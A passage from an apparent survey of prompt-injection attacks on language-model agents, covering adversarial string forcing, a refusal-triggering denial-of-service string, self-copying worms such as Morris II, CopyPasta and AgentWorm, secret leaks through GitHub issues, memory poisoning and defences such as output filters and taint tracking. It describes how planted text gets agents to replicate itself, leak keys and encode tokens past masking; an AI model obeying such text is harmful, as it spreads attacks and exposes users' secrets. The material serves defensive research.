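An older test does require exact output. It uses the 500 "harmful strings" that make up half of AdvBench, a test set that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The strings are short texts that include threats, discriminatory remarks and dangerous advice. For each string, an attacker searches for an input that makes the model produce it exactly. The paper's search starts with arbitrary tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them for others that make the target string more likely.

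This test searches for an input that makes the model write a target string, and the input that works may look like nonsense. It doesn't measure copying, because the model isn't given the string as a document to repeat. A high success rate shows that the search can force a model to write a particular sentence. A low rate may mean that the search was too weak, or that the output differed from the target by one word. Neither result shows what the model would do if a user pasted the same sentence and asked the model to repeat it, or if an agent came across it in an email.

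AdvBench's strings gave researchers a precise way to measure control over a model's output, at a time when much of the work on safety training concerned whether attackers could break that training. Studying laundering would take a simpler experiment. Researchers would give models the same passages in a user's message, a tool result and a file, ask for an exact copy in a reply and in a tool argument, and record refusals and changes separately.

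### Why most laundered text gives no reason to refuse

A model that refused to repeat any hateful or violent passage would still pay the fake invoice, because the account number is a string of digits and the email around it is polite. It would also copy a delivery address, a link to a software package, or a sentence such as "Finance approved this on Tuesday". None of these falls into the ten categories that Chu and colleagues tested, and all of them appear in legitimate messages every day.

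A refusal rule based only on whether content is offensive has the same weakness as a format check, because it doesn't distinguish the attacker's account number from the supplier's. It either allows both payments or blocks both, and an agent that blocks every payment is useless. A claimed approval is an even harder case, because the same sentence can be true in one email and false in another.

A model might still notice something suspicious, such as a sender's address that differs from the supplier's usual one. It would then be judging who wrote the text, which is the right thing to judge, but refusal training on harmful content is poor preparation for that. Attackers can also adapt by making a message look more ordinary, and they lose nothing by leaving out offensive language.

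Some of OpenAI's other rules are more relevant here than its content categories. Under the *Model Spec*, instructions inside tool results and quoted text have no authority by default, and models should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. In October 2025 OpenAI added that a model may sometimes give relevant tool output implicit authority, if doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. An agent needs an exception like this to act on an invoice, but the exception doesn't help it tell whose account number is on the invoice.

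Refusal stops some attacks, for example when a model declines to summarise a transcript that contains planted instructions. But stricter refusal training would also make models less useful to honest users. A complaints department receives threats and insults, and an agent that stopped at each one would leave the most urgent messages unanswered. Im and colleagues found that models already refuse many requests to make such text less harmful.

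### A test string that made Claude stop

An attacker may also want a model to refuse. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes how a harmless string could stop Anthropic's Claude models from answering. Anthropic had published the string so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. From Claude 4 onwards, a safety classifier could interrupt a response while the model was producing it. The calling program then received a refusal code, possibly after part of an answer, and no explanatory message. The string let developers trigger this without writing a dangerous prompt.

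The string worked wherever it appeared in the model's input. An attacker could put it in a support ticket, a wiki page, a log file or a shared chat, and Claude would stop once the harness passed that text to it. The string contained no threat or instruction, and the user's request could be innocent. Frichette reports that it affected both the models and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that someone had already used the technique in malware.

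Many harnesses store the conversation and send it again with each new message. If the string was in the stored history, every later request failed too, until someone removed the string or started a new conversation. One entry containing the string in a ticket system could therefore halt an automated process that depended on Claude, such as sorting tickets or reviewing code. A malicious customer could also use the string to stop an automated compliance check on their own account.

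Frichette attributed the risk to developers putting untrusted text into the model's input without safeguards, not to a flaw in Claude itself. Frichette recommended filtering out the string before it reached the model, removing the affected part of the history after a refusal, and passing the task to a person or a simpler program if the model still would not answer. Filtering was unusually easy in this case because the filter had to match only one known string.

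By May 2026 Anthropic had changed its system so that the string no longer had this effect. Attackers can still try to provoke a refusal with ordinary toxic text. Judging by Im and colleagues' results, that would be much less reliable, since the highest refusal rate for any model and collection of posts was only about a third. But an attacker who can submit many tickets does not need every one to work, and if the harness keeps resending a refused message, one refusal may be enough to cause a lasting failure.

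## Text that gets itself copied into emails and source code

The fake invoice attack ends after one bad payment. An attacker can also plant text that includes an instruction to copy it, so that each copy reaches a new reader whose agent may copy it again. Security researchers call a program that spreads between computers this way a worm. These attacks are harder than the fake invoice because the model has to follow the planted instruction as well as copy text, but one message can reach people the attacker has never contacted.

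*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated an early example of self-copying text with a mock mailbox. A chat assistant read an email that contained an instruction to send the same instruction to all the user's contacts. The assistant asked for the contacts and composed an email to each of them. No emails were sent because the researchers were standing in for the mail program.

### How Morris II moves between mailboxes

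Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, used this idea to build a working worm, which they named Morris II after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II targets email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These assistants store past emails in a database. When the user writes a message, the assistant searches the database for similar emails and adds them to the model's input, so that the draft can draw on earlier correspondence.

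Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant works this way, and an attacker sends the bookkeeper an email that mentions the company by name, which the assistant stores. A week later a sales manager emails a question, and the assistant retrieves ten related emails to help draft a reply, including the attacker's. The model follows the instructions in that email, so it answers the question and adds a copy of the attacker's text. Once the bookkeeper sends the reply, the sales manager's assistant stores it, and the same thing can happen when the sales manager next writes to someone. The attacker does nothing after the first email. The paper's title calls such worms "zero-click", and nobody has to open a link or an attachment, but in this example the bookkeeper still has to send the draft.

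The planted text has three parts: a jailbreak *j*, which is wording that gets the model to follow what comes next, an instruction *r* to replicate the text, and an instruction *m* to do something harmful. Cohen and colleagues write the requirement for a model *G* as

*G*(*pre*₁ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *suf*₁) → *pre*₂ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *p*₂ ‖ *suf*₂,

where ‖ joins two pieces of text, *pre* and *suf* are ordinary text before and after, and *p*₂ is the result of the harmful task. The ordinary text can change with every email, but the three parts have to come through intact so that the next model can act on them.

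The harmful task in the main test was to list private details from the user's other emails. The attacker never receives this list, because the mail program chooses the recipient and the model writes only the text. The list goes to whomever the user is writing to, which can embarrass the user. An attacker would gain more from a link to a fake website, which Cohen and colleagues used in a later test.

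### Twenty employees and twenty hops

Cohen and colleagues ran the worm on an assistant they had built, using real emails from the American energy company Enron. They picked 20 employees at random and took 50 sent and 50 received emails from each, or 2,000 in all. They added the planted email to each employee's database and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,000 replies, 1,000 expanded versions of existing emails and 1,000 new emails from a subject line. Their combined success rate required the assistant to retrieve the planted email, the model to reproduce the three parts character for character, and the output to contain at least one private detail.

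With 20 emails in the model's input, the combined rate was about 20% for replies and expanded emails. The rate was lower for new emails because their subject lines didn't mention Enron, so the assistant retrieved the planted email less often.

Retrieval was a bigger obstacle than copying. The planted email opened with the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron, which made it resemble company mail. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the database, it found this version 77.1% of the time, but found a version that opened with congratulations only 19.5% of the time. Each database held only about 100 emails, so an input of 20 emails covered a fifth of it. A real mailbox may hold thousands, so a single planted email would have to outrank far more messages to be retrieved. An attacker could send several emails on different subjects to improve the odds.

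The 20-hop test measured how long the text keeps being copied once assistants retrieve it. Cohen and colleagues put the 20 employees in a random order, had the model write an email for the first employee with the planted text in its input, passed the result to the second, and so on. They repeated this for 50 random orders, with inputs of 10 to 100 emails. The share of emails with both an exact copy and private data stayed above 90% until the eleventh hop, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on the size of the input.

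More than 90% of the chains still carried the text after eleven hops, an average loss of less than 1% per hop. At that rate, more than 80% would still have carried it after twenty hops. The actual decline was steeper, so later copies seem to have been harder to reproduce than earlier ones. The paper attributes the decline to randomness in the model's output, but that doesn't explain why it accelerated.

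With ten emails in the input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the last hop. Models spread the attack more effectively when they copied text reliably and followed instructions in the input. All the models tested date from 2024, so these figures are poor estimates for current assistants.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025), a later version of the work, renamed the worm RAGworm and reported that each infected assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days, depending on how many emails its user sent. At the earlier rate of one success in five, this would take about 100 emails to people who all use a vulnerable assistant. That is at least 33 a day, and few people write that many. *AgentWorm* (2026), which describes a worm that spreads through agents' instruction files, dismisses Morris II as an attack on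 "toy sandboxes". The 2025 paper partly answers this criticism with a demonstration on Google's commercial Gemini Workspace.

### A stranger's text under a colleague's name

The first planted email comes from a stranger, so people have little reason to trust it. The next copy comes from the bookkeeper's address, in reply to a question from the sales manager. It passes a check that the address is genuine, because the bookkeeper's account did send it. Like the "assistant" role on a copied account number, the sender field is accurate but doesn't record who wrote the text.

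People reasonably read a colleague's reply with less suspicion than a stranger's email. A model that is given the sender's name may do the same, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this by varying the sender.

The change of sender also weakens one of the defences in their paper, in which an assistant could store only emails from known senders, or only those that its user sent or answered. Cohen and colleagues point out that this leaves the assistant with less context. A list of known senders would block the stranger's first email, but if the text enters one colleague's mailbox by any other route, every later copy comes from a known sender. Storing only sent mail has a similar gap, because the infected reply is a sent email.

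### A fake licence in the source code

Coding agents can also spread planted text. *Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025) describes the CopyPasta License Attack, a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer. The text is in a README, the file that introduces a software project, inside a comment that doesn't appear on the displayed page but is visible to an agent reading the raw file. The comment imitates a software licence whose terms require the agent to copy the licence into every file it creates or edits. The comment is also formatted to look like a request from the user.

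HiddenLayer asked Cursor, an AI code editor, to create a project from a template whose README contained a fake licence in a hidden comment. Cursor copied the comment into a new README and added a line of code that the fake licence required. The line was nearly harmless, but an attacker could have asked for a backdoor instead. Three other coding tools, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the text into new files.

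A licence notice is a good disguise for the attack because many real licences require people who reuse code to keep the notice, so developers want an assistant that preserves such notices. Yeung attributes the attack's success partly to the importance coding models give to licensing.

HiddenLayer sells security products. The demonstration shows that four tools could copy the text in September 2025, but Yeung doesn't report how often they did, and current versions may no longer do so.

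Dangerous code can also spread without any instruction to copy it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tests agents on versions of a codebase that differ only in how secure the related code is, and finds that agents carry existing vulnerabilities into new code. An attacker might therefore only need to place an insecure example where agents look for patterns to follow.

### What a commit adds

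Developers save changes to a repository as commits, each with an author's name. When an agent makes the commit from a developer's computer, the author field usually contains the developer's name. If the project uses pull requests, which are proposals to add changes, a reviewer may also approve the commit. To people who later download the project, the text then appears to have been written by a known developer and accepted by a colleague.

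*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) compares two kinds of text on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone with an account can write an issue (a public bug report or request), a pull request or a comment, which the maintainers' agents read. Maintainers write the README, which visitors' agents read. When an agent copies a passage from an issue into a README and a maintainer accepts the change, visitors' agents receive an outsider's words as the project's own documentation.

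Accepting a pull request endorses its contents, but that endorsement is only as reliable as the reviewer's check. If the reviewer missed the hidden comment, the approval still makes the comment look safer to everyone who sees it later.

Nakibly and Babo also found that copying can make hidden text appear to come from someone who didn't write it. Many projects provide templates for new issues and pull requests, and some templates contain hidden text for AI agents. This text appears in each contributor's submission, under the contributor's name. If the researchers had not checked each project's old templates, they would have blamed the wrong person for 60% of the hidden passages that their classifiers had confirmed.

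### Issues, pull requests and leaked secrets in 2026

Several demonstrations in 2026 involved agents that read text from outsiders and post public comments. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes a researcher who put an instruction in the title of a pull request. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review then posted a comment containing its own API key, a secret code that gives access to a paid service. The same attack worked on agents from Google and GitHub.

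*GitLost* (Levi) describes a similar flaw that the security firm Noma found in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. An attacker could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one. The agent posted the data as public comments, according to *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026). Noma disclosed the flaw in July 2026, and Cross reports no confirmed use of it by real attackers.

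In both cases, the agent followed the outsider's text and leaked someone else's secret, but it did not publish the outsider's words. The nearest example of outside text shaping code is an older one from Trail of Bits. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) showed that hidden text in an issue could steer the changes that GitHub Copilot proposed in a pull request.

Real attacks of this kind are rare. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but agents still receive. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a maintainer's own agents, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the project first. The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed an attack in a visible title like the one OODA Loop describes.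 When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

Whether an agent can publish a secret depends on the software around it as well as on the model. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks in real, temporary GitHub repositories, and agents from every provider they tested failed against at least one serious attack. They also compared the real results for 69 possible attack routes with the predictions of three simulated test environments. Fourteen routes worked on the real system. The best simulator missed ten of them and predicted eight successes that the real system blocked, while the other two missed all fourteen. One reason was that GitHub's software had saved an access token in a file that the simulators didn't contain. These errors are a reason for caution about any result from a laboratory copy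 of an agent, including the results of the original Morris II tests.

### Whether people catch the copies

The obvious objection to both worms is that people read their emails and code changes before sending them. Yeung argues that Morris II "fell short in practice" because email agents usually require a person to vet each message. Cohen and colleagues accept that an attentive user could see the planted text or the list of private details. Invisible characters could hide the instructions, but the list would remain visible.

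CopyPasta has a similar weakness. Yeung calls such attacks "relatively noisy" because they often change several files at once, and recommends that developers review proposed changes. Some tools also show the user the copied comment, but a reviewer may mistake it for ordinary licence text, which people seldom read closely. Neither Yeung nor Cohen and colleagues measured how often reviewers notice the copies.

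*PixelLeak*, a September 2026 post by the security company Glow, gives some indirect evidence from a case with no attacker. It reports more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub. The developers had asked coding agents to summarise their changes and attach screenshots for review, and many agents put the screenshots where anyone could see them. The images show that agents' mistakes can get past people at many organisations. They don't give a failure rate, because Glow could not count the screenshots that someone stopped in time. Reviewers may also treat a paragraph of text differently from an image link.

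Some agents also post without anyone checking. Isbarov and colleagues studied workflows in which a pull request from an outsider starts the agent automatically. In September 2026, a GitHub search found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's coding agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. The search didn't establish how many of these run without approval. A project can require a maintainer to approve each run, but once the maintainer does, the agent is as exposed to attack as it would be without the requirement. A maintainer who sees only the displayed page has no reason to refuse a pull request with a hidden comment.

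Senders who review their drafts can stop a worm without catching every copy. The outbreak dies out if each infected assistant infects, on average, fewer than one new assistant before someone cleans it up. Suppose an infected assistant drafts 50 emails in that time, one in five carries the text, and half the recipients use a vulnerable assistant. This gives five new infections. If senders remove the text from 90% of infected drafts, the number falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out, but if they remove it from only 70%, the number is 1.5 and the outbreak grows.

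The calculation changes when different kinds of agents infect each other. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers two classes. Let *a* and *d* be the average numbers of new infections that an agent causes within its own class, both below one, and let *b* and *c* be the numbers it causes in the other class. The infection can keep growing if

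*bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

Matsuoka's example uses invented values of *a* = 0.75, *b* = 0.40, *c* = 0.55 and *d* = 0.45. The left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14, so the infection spreads, even though it would die out in either class alone. A company that reviews code carefully could still have a problem if its coding agents read text from carelessly reviewed email.

### Checking text on its way out

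Software can also inspect an agent's output before anyone sends or posts it. Cohen and colleagues built a filter called the Virtual Donkey, which relies on the fact that a worm has to copy itself. It compares each draft with the emails in the model's input, using three standard measures of text overlap. A small classifier takes the highest score on each measure and decides whether to warn the user. On Enron emails, it caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of ordinary drafts. The 2025 version, DonkeyRail, had a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and took at most 38 milliseconds.

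Even at such a low rate, most alarms can be false. If one draft in 10,000 contained a worm, the Virtual Donkey would raise about 150 false alarms for each real one, and users might start to dismiss the warnings. The filter also separated worms from ordinary drafts less well on a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails. Cohen and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know how it works. Such an attacker could ask the model to reword the text in each copy, which would reduce the overlap but might break the instructions. A short string such as an account number would probably escape the filter because it makes up so little of an email.

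GitHub hides known secrets in the logs of automated workflows, but one attack in Nakibly and Babo's collection included a way around this. In July 2026, someone opened what looked like an ordinary bug report in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Its hidden comment contained instructions for the project's agent to encode an access token before copying it into a variable. The encoded token no longer matches the secret that GitHub looks for, so a later step could print it in full.

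Removing hidden comments is simpler and worked better in Nakibly and Babo's tests. When they stripped the comments from what the agents read, none of the 43 attacks succeeded. A harness could also strip hidden comments from everything an agent writes, which would stop CopyPasta from leaving a hidden copy in a new README. Stripping comments would not help against visible text, such as an instruction in a pull request's title or a fake licence in a Python file.

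Stripping all hidden comments would also break some projects' own systems. About two thirds of the hidden passages that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, pull requests and comments were notes that projects' agents had left for one another, such as claims on a task or instructions for the next agent. In ten projects, 47 of these notes recorded approvals or skipped checks. Anyone who can comment can write a note in the same format. An agent that checks which account posted each note could ignore a forged note, unless another of the project's agents had already copied it into its own comment.

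## Memory and instruction files that turn copied text into standing orders

Agents write notes for themselves and for one another. A language model retains nothing between sessions, so the harness stores what the agent should remember in files or a database and later puts some of it back into the model's input. If an agent copies an attacker's text into one of these notes, that one copy can influence every later session, even after the original email or web page is gone.

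### From a tool result to the system prompt

OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers, keeps its notes in a folder of plain text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, AGENTS.md holds its working rules and start-up steps, and memory files hold facts it has learned. According to *AgentWorm*, the harness loads these files into the system prompt at the start of every session without checking who wrote them. The agent can edit them with its ordinary file tools.

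Suppose the bookkeeper's agent reads a web page that recommends sending a copy of every invoice to a certain address, and the agent adds this to AGENTS.md. The sentence first appears in a tool result, at the bottom of the instruction hierarchy, but the next morning the harness loads it into the system prompt, at the top, without anyone having decided to give it more authority. It crosses the trust boundary again every time the harness starts and loads the file. Training a model to respect the hierarchy doesn't help, because the model would be right to treat the system prompt as authoritative.

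A stored file can be dangerous even if it never reaches the system prompt. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, searched the code of three agent frameworks and found 31 stored files that end up in the model's input. Of these, 26 went into the user's turn, including task lists that the harness reads on a schedule. Models followed planted text more often in the user's turn than in the system prompt. Zha and Wang suggest this is because models treat the user's turn as a direct request, and because text near the end of the input has more influence. They rate compliance only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

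### How AgentWorm spreads

AgentWorm, which its developers described in March 2026, is a worm that lives in AGENTS.md. It works in three phases:

1. **Persistence.** An infected agent contacts another agent in a shared chat and persuades it to add the worm's text to its own AGENTS.md. The text goes into both the start-up steps and the rules for group chats.
2. **Execution.** When the second agent restarts, the harness loads the file and the agent carries out the planted start-up step.
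3. **Propagation.** The planted chat rule makes the agent pass the text on during ordinary conversations.

The researchers tried three ways of delivering the text: a link to a web page, a skill (an add-on package of instructions) from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a chat message containing the text. The start-up step either collected information about the computer, used up its resources or fetched further orders from a server. The researchers tested each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of eight conversational turns.

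| Model | Wrote the text | Ran it after a restart | Passed it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

All three phases succeeded in 63% of trials. Skills worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for chat messages and 51% for links. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the planted command after a restart, but some agents that refused still passed the worm on. An owner who looked only for harmful commands would miss these infections.

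In all 90 further trials, the text was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts. The harness loads the file unchanged, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the text for it to survive. Exact copying mattered more when the worm moved between agents. In chains of up to five hops, the worm travelled 4.8 hops on average through skills and 4.1 through links, but only 3.0 through chat messages, where each model had to write the text out again. The instructions became vaguer along the way, and an order from a coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a colleague. Attackers can avoid this by having each agent pass on a pointer to the original.

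The researchers also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a framework made by Nous Research. With Minimax-M2.5, the skill route succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous patterns and loads a skill's full text only when the agent needs it. These measures reduced the success rate, but the researchers could get past the scanner by changing the commands.

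The test chats contained no people and little other traffic, so the worm would probably spread more slowly in real use. The researchers project that even a network of agents running Kimi-K2.5 would settle at about 95% infected. This projection is better read as an illustration than a forecast, because it assumes that in each cycle every agent meets five others and owners clean up only 5% of infections.

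### Protective rules in the same file

Many OpenClaw users try to protect their agents by adding safety rules to SOUL.md or AGENTS.md. The researchers tested three sets of such rules, all from public guides and templates, on four of the models. Without any rules, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%, and a rule that outside content is data rather than instructions lowered it to 53%. With the strictest set, which told the agent never to change its own files at an outsider's request, the worm still succeeded in 37% of trials.

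The main reason was that the protective rule and the worm's text could end up in the same file. The model gave them equal authority and tended to follow whichever was more specific, usually the worm's numbered steps.

Controls outside the model had clearer effects. Restricting shell commands stopped the planted start-up step, but agents still wrote the worm into AGENTS.md in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because OpenClaw edits files through a different tool. Running all tools in a sandbox, a temporary container whose contents disappear after the session, reduced the success rate of every phase to zero. The sandbox would presumably also discard useful changes to AGENTS.md, which is a drawback for an agent that is supposed to learn. None of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on, though private installations may differ.

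### Facts that an agent chooses to remember

AgentWorm has to get an agent to edit its own rules. Memory features are an easier target because the agent is supposed to save things without anyone asking. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways for text to enter long-term memory. An agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, which requires text that looks like a command. It can also save text that doesn't look like a command when it follows a standing policy to save whatever seems useful, saves a summary on reaching its input limit, or turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

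To measure the risk, researchers built a benchmark of 3,240 cases and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. Each case placed an attacker's text in material the agent read during a task. The researchers then checked whether the text, or a paraphrase, was in the agent's memory. If it was, they made a related request in a new session to see whether the memory affected the response.

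OpenClaw stored the attacker's text in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Of the stored memories, 17% affected a later session on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack, then averaging across types, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come from the software around it. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and it loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for one. (In this benchmark the attacker's text went into searchable memory, whereas AgentWorm used a file that OpenClaw always loads.)

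Some of the attacks were just a false statement presented as an ordinary fact, such as a made-up company procedure. OpenClaw stored 8% of these and Hermes 65%. Such attacks are hard to filter. The best of four prompt-injection detectors caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of attacks without them. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which used plainly worded false statements, also found that such defences do not cover memory poisoning.

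The benchmark may underestimate the danger in some settings. In the email, Slack and web cases, the planted text arrived in a block marked as external and the agent had instructions not to trust it, but real harnesses often provide no such warning.

### Memories that wait for the right request

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested a stronger attack on six models. They had one model write the planted text and another criticise it, and repeated this until they had a template that worked across many documents. They then made 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, a legal filing or code, with a false memory about the user. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave in conversation, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as where to send files.

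The table shows how often each model saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory tool. The last column shows how often a retrieved memory about actions influenced a later task on a related subject.

| Model | Saved: conversation | Saved: actions | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 7% | 60% |
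| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 67% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 89% | 80% |

A simpler attack, which hid the false memory in a fake product review, worked on GPT-5.5 in only 4% of the conversation cases. A model that resists crude attempts may therefore have little protection against a well-prepared attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6's protection came mostly from not saving planted memories. It resisted most attempts to plant a memory about actions, but once such a memory was in its input, it acted on it in 60% of related tasks.

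False memories had much less effect on unrelated tasks. A separate model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false ones for 90–98% of related requests and 3–18% of unrelated ones. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval ranks memories by similarity and never checks whether they can be trusted. An attacker can exploit this by wording a memory to resemble the questions a user is likely to ask.

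When Pulipaka and colleagues tested the whole sequence, from saving a memory to retrieving and using it, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and 3–66% of related agent tasks. It also planted a memory in 24 of 25 attempts through the public web versions of both ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers chose those attempts from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that the attack works on real products but don't measure how often.

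Better instructions in the system prompt helped some models greatly. With one optimised set of instructions, the share of conversation memories that Kimi-K2.6 saved fell to 6%. It rose to 65% when the researchers redesigned the attack with knowledge of those instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved none, even under the redesigned attack.

### Claude Code's memory files

Cisco demonstrated a related attack on Claude Code, which kept notes about each project in a file called MEMORY.md. The harness loaded the first 200 lines of that file into the system prompt.

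The user asked the agent to set up a project from an untrusted repository. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. One package contained an installation script that overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. The script also changed Claude Code's global settings so that extra text entered the model's input with every prompt, and changed the user's command-line settings so that the memory feature would turn back on automatically.

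The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a fixed phrase, and the agent did so every time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to store a secret API key, the agent recommended a source file that would be shared with other developers, and gave no warning.

In this case an ordinary script, rather than a model, wrote the text directly to disk, so a defence that checks only the model's output would have missed it. As in the other attacks, the harness then loaded the file without checking its origin, and the model treated its contents as the user's own rules.

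Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco considers this a significant improvement because the memories no longer have the same authority. However, the models Zha and Wang tested obeyed stored text even more readily when it appeared in the user's turn, so the benefit may depend partly on where the memories go instead.

Anthropic also told Cisco that it treats the computer's user and any script running as that user as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This is a common position in computer security, because a malicious script with the user's permissions can do plenty of damage without an AI agent. But a poisoned memory can be harder to notice than most such damage, and it can keep leading the agent to give bad advice after the user deletes the package.

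### Keeping tainted files out of the prompt

Zha and Wang's defence starts from the observation that a poisoned file does no harm while it sits on disk. The danger comes from a sequence of three events, which they write as

*W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *A*,

where ≺ means "happens before". First, attacker-influenced text enters a file *f*. Later, the harness exposes the file's contents to the model. Finally, the agent takes a high-risk action, such as sending a message, running a command or changing its own memory. The events can be weeks apart, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time may never see the connection.

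The defence, called RTW-A, breaks this sequence in different places for different kinds of file. Core instruction files such as AGENTS.md are sealed: the agent can't change them at all, and updates have to come from an administrator. For ordinary files, the harness keeps a taint mark and applies the rule

tainted file + exposure to the model + full powers → deny.

Conventional software can still process a tainted file if it returns only a limited result, such as an error code, to the model. The agent can propose any note for long-term memory, but each note first goes to a waiting area. The harness moves a note into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from an allowed source, and has limited authority and lifetime. Free-form instructions about future actions fail this check.

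None of this helps when an agent reads a stranger's email for the first time, because the harness has no earlier file write to block. RTW-A therefore lets the agent read the email but then limits what it can do. The agent can still summarise or classify the message, but high-risk actions need approval or are unavailable until the harness resets the model's input or an outside check clears the material.

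Zha and Wang prove that no attacker's text can complete the sequence under these rules. The proof is short. Text that comes back through a file meets the ban on exposing tainted files, and text that arrives directly from outside triggers the reduced powers. It relies on four assumptions:

- The harness controls every exposure of a file to the model and every high-risk action.
- Taint marks survive between sessions and stay with a file if it moves.
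- The system starts with a reliable distinction between clean and untrusted files.
- Only something outside the model can remove a mark.

The first assumption is hard to meet. The installation script in Cisco's demonstration wrote to memory files without going through the agent's tools, so a harness that labelled only the agent's own writes would have left those files unlabelled.

Zha and Wang tested the defence on one framework, where it blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued but give no figures. The defence could still disrupt that work considerably. If payments count as high-risk, the agent would need approval for every invoice it reads in an email.

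### Authority that depends on where text came from

A taint mark is useful only if it stays with the text when the agent processes it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, show how easily it can be lost. In their example, a web page tells the agent to resume a certain workflow in future, and the model that writes memories records this as the user's own workflow. In one test, only 8% of the attacks led to the attacker's action in the next task, but 99% of the memories presented the outsider's text as something like user history. If the agent read these memories in a later task, nothing in their wording would alert it to where the text came from.

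Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes fixing each memory's authority when it is saved, based on the channel it came through. A monitor outside the model labels each memory by its channel, regardless of the wording. Text from the user or an authenticated, trusted tool can support consequential actions such as payments. The agent's own notes can inform its answers. Text from anywhere else can't support a consequential action.

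Louck compares this with defences that judge a memory by its content or by a record of what it was derived from. Let *D*(*x*) be the authority that a defence gives to memory *x*, on a scale from untrusted through agent to trusted. The defence is "malleable" if an attacker can find a transformation *τ* such that

*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

without real approval from a trusted party. In other words, the attacker can launder the memory. Louck considers three such transformations.

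An agent may read a web page and save the main points as a note in its own words. The note looks harmless, and the record of which page it came from may be lost. Under Louck's rule, a note based on untrusted text is itself untrusted, however the agent words it.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent passes an account number from a stranger's email to the company's own formatting tool, which returns the same number with spaces in it. The number now comes from a trusted tool. Louck's monitor marks a tool's output as untrusted if any input to the call was untrusted. This rule doesn't depend on how the tool works, but it will sometimes mark a sound result as untrusted.

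An attacker can put the same account number in an email, on a web page and in a shared document so that the sources appear to agree. A defence that treats repetition as evidence would accept the number. Louck's monitor ignores agreement between untrusted sources, however many there are.

Legitimate outside information still needs a way to become usable, and two forms of endorsement provide it. The monitor allows a payment to a new account if at least two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm the account number. Two services that share an administrator or a data source count as one. Alternatively, the user can approve the payment. The approval works once, and only for that account and amount, so an attacker can't obtain it for one payment and use it for another.

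### What Louck's proof covers

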